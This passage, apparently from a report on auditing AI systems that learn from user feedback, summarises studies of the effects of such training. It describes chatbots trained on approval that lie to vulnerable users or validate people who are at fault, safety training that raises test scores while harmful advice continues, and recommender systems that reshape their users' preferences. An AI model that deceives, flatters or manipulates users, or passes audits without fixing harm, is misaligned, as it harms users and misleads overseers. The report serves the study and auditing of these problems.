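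Two remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety training, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved scores on the safety tests, so an auditor might have thought it had worked. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. Williams and colleagues recommend examining answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, which an outside auditor can do only with the developer's help.

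The researchers ran these experiments only on simulated users and wrote the users' weaknesses themselves. The results show that training on approval can teach a model to pick out vulnerable people, but not how often training on real users' feedback does so.

In a newer test, a different fault appeared when the model couldn't tell users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to be empathetic, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. They varied only the share of users, from none to half, who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them.

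Before training, the model told about 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers hardly changed this share, but every ten percentage points of validation-seekers added to the mix raised it by three to four points. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the rise, which averaged 11 points among people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 among those who made no request. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with both.

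When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model sided with users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided less with others who were at fault. This matches what Williams and colleagues found when users' traits were visible. An auditor therefore needs to know what information about users the model had during training to decide whether to look for harm to a few people or a small change in how the model treats everyone.

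Standard tests missed this fault too, and Zhang and colleagues want developers to report the mix of users as they would report a reward. That mix may change, though. If an agreeable chatbot attracts people who want validation and drives others away, the share of validation-seekers will rise, and the next round of training will make the chatbot more agreeable still. Zhang and colleagues estimate that raising that share from a quarter to half would add roughly 8 to 11 points. Their simulation kept the mix fixed within each run, so it did not test this feedback loop.

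### Hidden incentives to change users

A system that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system starts to change its users in this way. They call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. For example, a system that learns only from the next click does not learn that today's story can make next month's clicks easier to predict. A seemingly unrelated change in how the developer trains the system can lead it to act on the incentive.

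They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs it half a point now but gives it a full point in the next round:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

A learner that counts only its present reward should always defect, and simple learners did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often began to cooperate, although each still learned only from its present reward. Cooperating raised a learner's later rewards, so those that happened to cooperate were more likely to be copied.

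The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where showing a story raised readers' interest in its topic and affected how likely they were to return. With population-based training, the service predicted clicks more accurately but also changed its readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy in which learners regularly swap environments, so that none benefits from the changes it has made. The remedy worked in the game but not in the news service. Both setups were very simple, so they are better evidence that selection can reveal an incentive than of how strong the effect is on a real platform.

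Ordinary product testing could select versions in a similar way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, partly from users' conversations. The main reward came from trained annotators because Meta found users' reactions too noisy. But Meta selected training examples partly by predicting whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs up. It ran a seven-day randomised trial of each of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

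Choosing versions by a week's engagement favours whatever brings people back, which could include changing what they want. Engagement figures can't show whether this happened, since they would rise whether the characters became more interesting or people became dependent on them. An auditor who asked only about the training reward would miss this pressure, so the audit should also cover how the company chooses which version to keep.

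A system can change its users without harming them. Krueger and colleagues cite a collision warning that makes drivers more careful, and a good tutor changes what students know and enjoy. The standard has to specify which changes are acceptable, because comparing users with unexposed people can show that they differ but not whether anyone should object to the difference.

### How memory changes a model's conduct towards one person

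Memory and long conversations can also change how a chatbot treats one person. The auditor has a good baseline for the model in this case, because they can run the same weights on the same question with and without the person's history.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* made this comparison with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then had five models respond to requests for personal advice, with and without these records. Giving a model a short profile drawn from a student's conversations increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, a newer model, showed no significant change.

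The researchers also gave the models invented conversations instead of the students' own. These alone made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more. Some of the effect therefore comes from reading any long conversation. An auditor who compares a full memory only with an empty one will wrongly attribute the whole effect to information about the user. In a separate test on political explanations, two models reflected students' views more closely only when they could infer them.

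How a product stores memories can also affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems, which extract notes from past chats, with giving models the chat history itself. The memory systems made sycophancy worse, and extracting the notes was a main cause, perhaps because a note can preserve a person's opinion without the discussion around it. *PersistBench* identifies three kinds of notes that mislead models even when the question asks for an objective answer: strong beliefs, flattering self-descriptions and claims to expertise. An auditor therefore needs the stored notes as well as the conversations to reproduce what a person experienced.

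Deleting the notes restores the model's earlier behaviour but does not undo the changes in its user. Someone who has spent a year with an agreeable chatbot may ask different questions and expect different answers.

### Switching a feed on and off

Experiments with social media feeds provide the best evidence on whether people change back. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. One possible explanation is that the algorithm had no political influence.

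*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users, 76% of whom already had the algorithmic feed, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. They paid participants to stay on the assigned setting, so they did not need X's cooperation. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

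The design contains two experiments. One compares people who began on the chronological feed and either stayed or switched to the algorithm, and the other compares people who began on the algorithmic feed and either stayed or switched away from it:

| Effect of switching, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
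| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were, even though about three times as many people took part in the switching-off experiment. Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or their hostility towards the other party.

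Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching to the chronological feed. This explanation is convincing, but the two groups also differed from the start. Most people on the chronological feed had presumably rejected X's default setting, and they may respond to an algorithm differently from other users. X's algorithm may also have changed since 2023.

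The result matters for the dispute over versions because Perdomo and colleagues' theory assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when a developer uses it. If so, restoring an old version would also restore the old users. On X, people's histories seem to matter. An auditor who only switched the algorithm off would have missed its effect, and two audits of the same feed could give different results depending on what its users had seen before.

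### Choosing a baseline

Auditors have four main ways to estimate what users would have been like without a system, or with a different version of it:

| Baseline | What the auditor or company does | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out users | keeps some people off the system from launch | effects that also reach those people through others |
| Randomised feeds | assigns existing users to different versions | changes that happened before the trial |
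| Simulated users | runs the loop from the beginning with a program in place of people | whether real people would respond in the same way |
| Replayed logs | gives recorded conversations to different versions | what people would have said after a different answer |

Held-out users come closest to the unexposed readers in the news example, but the company has to set them aside before launch. They also live among people who use the system. If friends pass on a fifth of the app's effect, the held-out readers' taste will be 1.2 instead of 1, and an auditor will measure a shift of 0.8 when the real shift is 1. People who chose not to use a popular system are a poor substitute, because they may already have differed from its users before the system existed.

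Randomised trials are easier to arrange, and companies run them constantly. But trials that compare each version only with the last can make a growing effect appear to shrink. In the news example, readers who see stories rated 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 have tastes of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 respectively. Three successive trials would find differences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while the total shift grew to 0.875. To measure the total, the company would have to keep one group on the first version throughout.

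Even that group may not be enough if the company trains a single model on everyone's reactions. Measuring the effect of the loop would require several separate loops. For example, a company could divide its users into ten regions, retrain the model on local feedback in five of them and leave it unchanged in the rest. The sample size would then be ten regions, regardless of how many people lived in them. Zhang and colleagues similarly counted each training run as one result when they used simulations to estimate the effect of the mix of users.

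Simulated users make such repetition practical, and no real person is harmed if the model learns to manipulate them. Their weakness, as with the simulated patients described earlier, is that people are hard to simulate accurately. Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Simulations are therefore most useful for finding out what effects a training method could have, which the auditor can then look for in real users.

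Replayed logs contain real people's words, but those people were responding to a particular model, so replaying works well for another model's next answer and less well for each answer after that. The students in the two-week study, for example, talked only to GPT 4.1 Mini. A less agreeable model might have led them to drop a subject or reveal something else, and replaying their logs cannot recover those conversations.

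A company can combine these methods at modest cost if it plans early. It could survey users before launch, keep a small group on the first version and save the logs. An auditor who arrives two years later can still replay conversations and run new trials, but can't observe users as they were before they used the system.

### When the audit enters the loop

An auditor who tests a system that learns from its users becomes one of those users. If the auditor accepts a suggestion or complains about an answer, that reaction may become part of the reward. The auditor's questions may also become training data, in which case the next version could do well on the same audit without improving elsewhere.

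Another company can also train its model on the data. Grok 4.5, which SpaceXAI developed with Cursor, was trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including users' interactions with code and software tools, according to So (2026), in *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model*. An auditor who had tested Cursor with ordinary accounts would need to find out whether those sessions were in the training data before using the same tasks to test Grok.

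Text can also reach a later model through the web. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that GPT-3.5 was trained on web pages that included GPT-3 answers users had selected and shared. The paper proves that training on the outputs people choose to keep is a form of reinforcement learning whose reward nobody wrote down. An auditor who publishes questions with good answers may therefore help train the next model on them.

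Learning from an audit's questions would probably change the system's general behaviour very little. An audit of 5,000 questions would make up only one in 80,000 of the requests Cursor's Tab receives in a day. The effect on the audit's results could be much larger, because a model can learn the answer to an unusual question after seeing it only a few times.

Auditors can ask the company to exclude their accounts from training, but the company then knows which accounts are theirs and could treat them better. Ordinary accounts avoid that problem, but the company could train on the questions sent through them. A sensible compromise is to use both kinds of account, compare the results, and reserve for the next audit a set of questions that the auditor has never sent to any system.
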